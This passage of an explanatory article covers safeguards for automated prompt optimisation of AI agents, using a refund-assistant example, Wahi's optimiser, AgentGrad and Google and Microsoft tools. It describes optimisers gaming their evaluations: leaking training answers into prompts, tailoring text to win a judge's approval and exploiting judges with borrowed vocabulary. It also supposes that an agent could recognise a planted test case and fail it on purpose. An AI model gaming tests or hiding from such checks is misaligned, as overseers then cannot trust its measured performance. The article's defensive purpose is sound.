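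This makes the standard much stricter. Suppose a new prompt changes the result on 17 of the 100 requests. At least 13 of those changes would have to be fixes for the prompt to pass a single check, and at least 15 if the shop plans ten checks. If the shop kept the same holdout even after accepting a change, ten yes-or-no answers could lead the optimiser to any of 1,023 prompts, so dividing by ten would no longer be enough.

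### How answers get into prompts

Answers can also reach a prompt directly. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an optimiser that uses right answers as hints. The optimiser tunes several models that work together, such as one that searches for documents and one that writes the final answer. When they fail on a training question, it gives the last model a hint based on the right answer and runs that model again. If the result is still wrong, it gives the hint to the model before that, and so on. Once a hint works, a language model compares the corrected output with the failed one and criticises the prompt. Another call groups similar criticisms and turns each group into general advice for the edit.

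Chu and colleagues used a judge to look for the right answers at each of these stages, then examined the finished prompts.

| Stage | Items containing answers or case-specific text |
|---|---|
| Corrected outputs | 218 of 973 (22.4%) |
| Criticisms of single cases | 112 of 973 (11.5%) |
| General advice | 0 of 312 |
| Final prompts | 3 of 48 |

Turning criticisms into general advice seems to remove most of the leakage. However, zero leaks in 312 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a judge may miss a reworded answer. The specific text in the three final prompts may have come from the worked examples, which the model that writes the prompts also sees.

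Copied training answers do not inflate the score on cases separate from the training set. The study's tuned prompts also beat those from other methods on five related benchmarks the optimiser had never used, so copying can't explain the gains. Copying is more likely to inflate the score when the training cases and the holdout overlap. If 40 customers bought coats from the same bad batch, a random split puts some of them on each side, and a prompt that memorises the batch number will do well on both. The shop should keep all requests about one batch on the same side, or use requests from a later month as the holdout.

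Some valid rules contain specific details, so banning all such details would go too far. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced tomorrow. "Faulty goods qualify for a year" passes because it comes from the shop's terms. "Refuse claims for more than £180" fails if the optimiser inferred it from three expensive coats, even though the shop might have had such a rule. The wording doesn't show where a rule came from, so someone has to trace its source. Some copying is easier to spot. Wahi's Teacher checks for runs of about ten words taken from a training case and for names that occur in only one case, which a simple program could also do.

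### Checks that no model can overrule

Before the Teacher sees an edit, Wahi's coordinating agent applies four mechanical checks. It rejects an edit that

- adds more than one worked example
- changes more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis called for a larger reorganisation
- contains phrases that tell the agent to read files, browse or run commands
- leaves a prompt that the software can't read, or changes the task or the required form of the output.

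The last of these is a *contract test*. For the refund assistant, it could run the new prompt on ten requests and check that each reply contains exactly one of the three permitted actions, a case number, and no payment above the purchase price. A prompt that had lost its instructions would probably fail this test immediately, whatever its score.

Wahi argues that such checks should decide the outcome because no argument can change their results. But a fixed rule can still be wrong, as were the program that gave every unreadable rating a 3 and the one that failed short quotations. Those rules did damage because they produced the score that the optimiser was trying to raise. A rule that can only reject edits is safer, since an edit that wrongly passes it gains nothing and must still pass the next test.

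Rejections can also be mistaken. The instructions for Wahi's optimiser allowed up to three new examples, but the check allowed only one, and this mismatch caused both rejections for too many examples. The search for forbidden phrases can wrongly accept edits, because it misses any unlisted wording.

The 13 rejections and reversals in Wahi's report show that the text of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The checks on wording stopped only five. The six edits that made the agent worse had passed all those checks, and the Teacher had approved them. One of Wahi's own repairs suggests why reading an edit is not enough. Agents kept trying to open a file they did not have. An instruction to stop fixed two of the four cases that had timed out when it was placed at the end of a section, and nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top and marked as taking priority.

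Running the tests uses by far the most tokens. In Wahi's largest run, testing used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000. It makes sense to start with the checks that use almost no compute, then apply the Teacher, then run the tests, although only the tests measure what the prompt does.

Several problems remain open. The Teacher is a judge, and the optimiser writes text to get its approval. After a rejection, the optimiser can try up to three times and keeps a record of the Teacher's objections, so an edit that passes on the third attempt may suit the Teacher better without being a better edit. Most of Wahi's holdouts have between four and eight cases, so one case can change the score by 12 to 25 points, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have no holdout. Wahi also says that three of the eleven kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy. These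 include a judge that ranks punctuation above unlawful terms, and one that rejects sound explanations because they use unfamiliar words.

### Cases that nobody can pass

Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, like the one that exposed the leaked answers. A perfect score triggers an investigation, and the system accepts no change until someone has ruled out a leak. Including one such case in each suite takes little effort and can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated.

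The expected answer has to be very hard to reach by accident. If the shop plants a request that it should obviously pay and records the expected action as "refuse", an overcautious assistant will pass without cheating. A better case would require the reply to contain a random twelve-character code that appears in neither the request nor the prompt, because an assistant that produces the code has almost certainly seen the answer file.

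The shop must also keep the planted case away from the optimiser. If the case appeared among the training failures, the optimiser would try to fix it and might copy the code into the prompt.

A planted case detects stolen answers but not other exploits. The prompt with the borrowed vocabulary would have failed the case, just as a legitimate prompt would, so its exploit would have gone undetected. An agent could also recognise the case and fail it deliberately. Wahi has not seen this happen but notes that it may still have happened.

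### Trying a change on customers

A prompt that passes every test may still do badly with real requests, so the last source of evidence is live use. The shop randomly assigns requests to the old and new prompts and compares the outcomes. The optimiser can't read or choose these requests in advance, which makes live results harder to influence than a fixed test. Live results still cover only what the shop records, so it should look at several outcomes together. For example, a drop in reopened cases is weak evidence of improvement if the technician also finds that more of the refused coats were faulty.

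A *staged release* limits the harm while evidence accumulates. The shop might give the new prompt 5% of requests, then 20%, then half. At 100 requests a day, the new prompt would handle 50 in the first ten days, and a supervisor could check each decision the same day. Suppose she overrides 10% of the old prompt's decisions, and the shop withdraws the new prompt if she overrides 12 or more of its first 50. A prompt that needed overriding 40% of the time would fail this test 99% of the time, while one as good as the old prompt would fail only about 0.3% of the time. The test would rarely catch a small decline, because a prompt that needed overriding 13% of the time would fail only about 2.5% of the time.

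A staged release is therefore good at catching disasters but poor at measuring small changes. The shop would need about four months of requests to confirm a rise from 80% to 82%, and it will be tempted to look at the results early. If the two prompts are equally good, and the shop checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, it will find one about 19% of the time instead of 5%. To correct for this, it can fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. A looser threshold is reasonable for withdrawing a prompt, since going back to the old one unnecessarily does little harm.

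*Rollback* means restoring the previous version. To do this properly, the shop has to save the model version, stored notes and tool settings along with the prompt. The old prompt may also behave differently when restored. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* warns that an agent can change without any edit to its code, for instance when a new model replaces the old one. Rollback also does not undo decisions already made. The shop can write to customers it wrongly refused, but it probably won't recover money it paid to the wrong people.

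Old records can reduce the number of risky trials. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh describe a procedure that uses some logged decisions to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. It returns the new policy only if a lower bound on its estimated performance exceeds a required level. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution. For two prompts, an approximate version of the rule is to switch only if

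Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(old) − 1.645 × (standard error of the gap) > 0

which limits the chance of accepting a prompt that is no better to about 5%.

Suppose the shop is using prompt B and considering prompt A, which is an estimated 5 points ahead on a month's log of 1,000 requests. With plain weighting, the standard error was 6.5 points, so the lower bound is −5.7 points and the shop keeps B. The doubly robust estimate had a standard error of 3.3 points, so the lower bound is −0.4 points and the shop still keeps B. With two months of records, the standard error falls to about 2.3 points. The lower bound is then about +0.4 points, even after the shop raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96 to allow for testing twice, so the shop switches to A.

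Thomas and colleagues also give bounds that do not rely on this normal approximation, but those bounds need more data. None of the bounds can correct for a misleading outcome measure. If the log marks customers as satisfied when they have given up, the procedure will accept, with high confidence, a prompt that makes customers give up.

### What Google and Microsoft offer

Commercial tools have adopted some of these precautions, although most available accounts come from the tools' makers. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe a Google tool that tests an AI agent and proposes fixes. The component that proposes a fix never grades it, and a person must approve every fix. The grades come from language models, and Melnyk and Dai advise users to trust differences between runs more than any single score.

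Their main example is a travel assistant that sometimes ignored changes customers made during a conversation. In 25 conversations simulated by another model, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5% after a fix, or from four failures to about one.

Having one system propose changes and another grade them also doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In the example, a Google service did the grading, but the coding agent that proposed fixes had also chosen the measures and written one of them. Wahi's optimiser didn't grade its own work either, but it still found words that the judge scored highly. The same change in a refund assistant would be safer if someone outside the loop had written the measure and checked a sample of the grades.

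Microsoft (2026) introduced its agent optimiser in June as a private preview. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the November update connects the optimiser to records of live conversations, experts' annotations and evaluations, though the optimiser is still in preview. In the process described in a November post by Microsoft, people review labels for a sample of conversations, the optimiser searches on training and validation cases, and an engineer reviews the result. The results of a separate set of held-out tests then determine whether the new version goes live. The customer's own team has to supply the reviewed labels, the release rules and the staged routing, so much of the decision's trustworthiness depends on that team.

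Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* reports that some fixes passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on inputs outside it, and gives this as the reason for having a developer approve each change. Wahi's six reversals suggest that reading a change may not be enough. In the version Microsoft describes, an approved change replaced the old agent completely, and a way to test the two side by side was still being built. The software can also generate test cases and a measure from a one-paragraph description of the agent. If the refund shop's description left out the rule on faulty goods, as its prompt did, the generated tests would probably leave it out too.

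Experts' corrections can fill such gaps. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback* recommends collecting 100 cases in which a person rejected an agent's proposed action and clearly explained why, and turning them into tests. A new prompt that fails them does not go live. The shop could do this with its supervisor's overrides, but it should also include decisions she approved. If every override corrected a wrong refusal, a prompt that paid every claim would pass all 100 tests.
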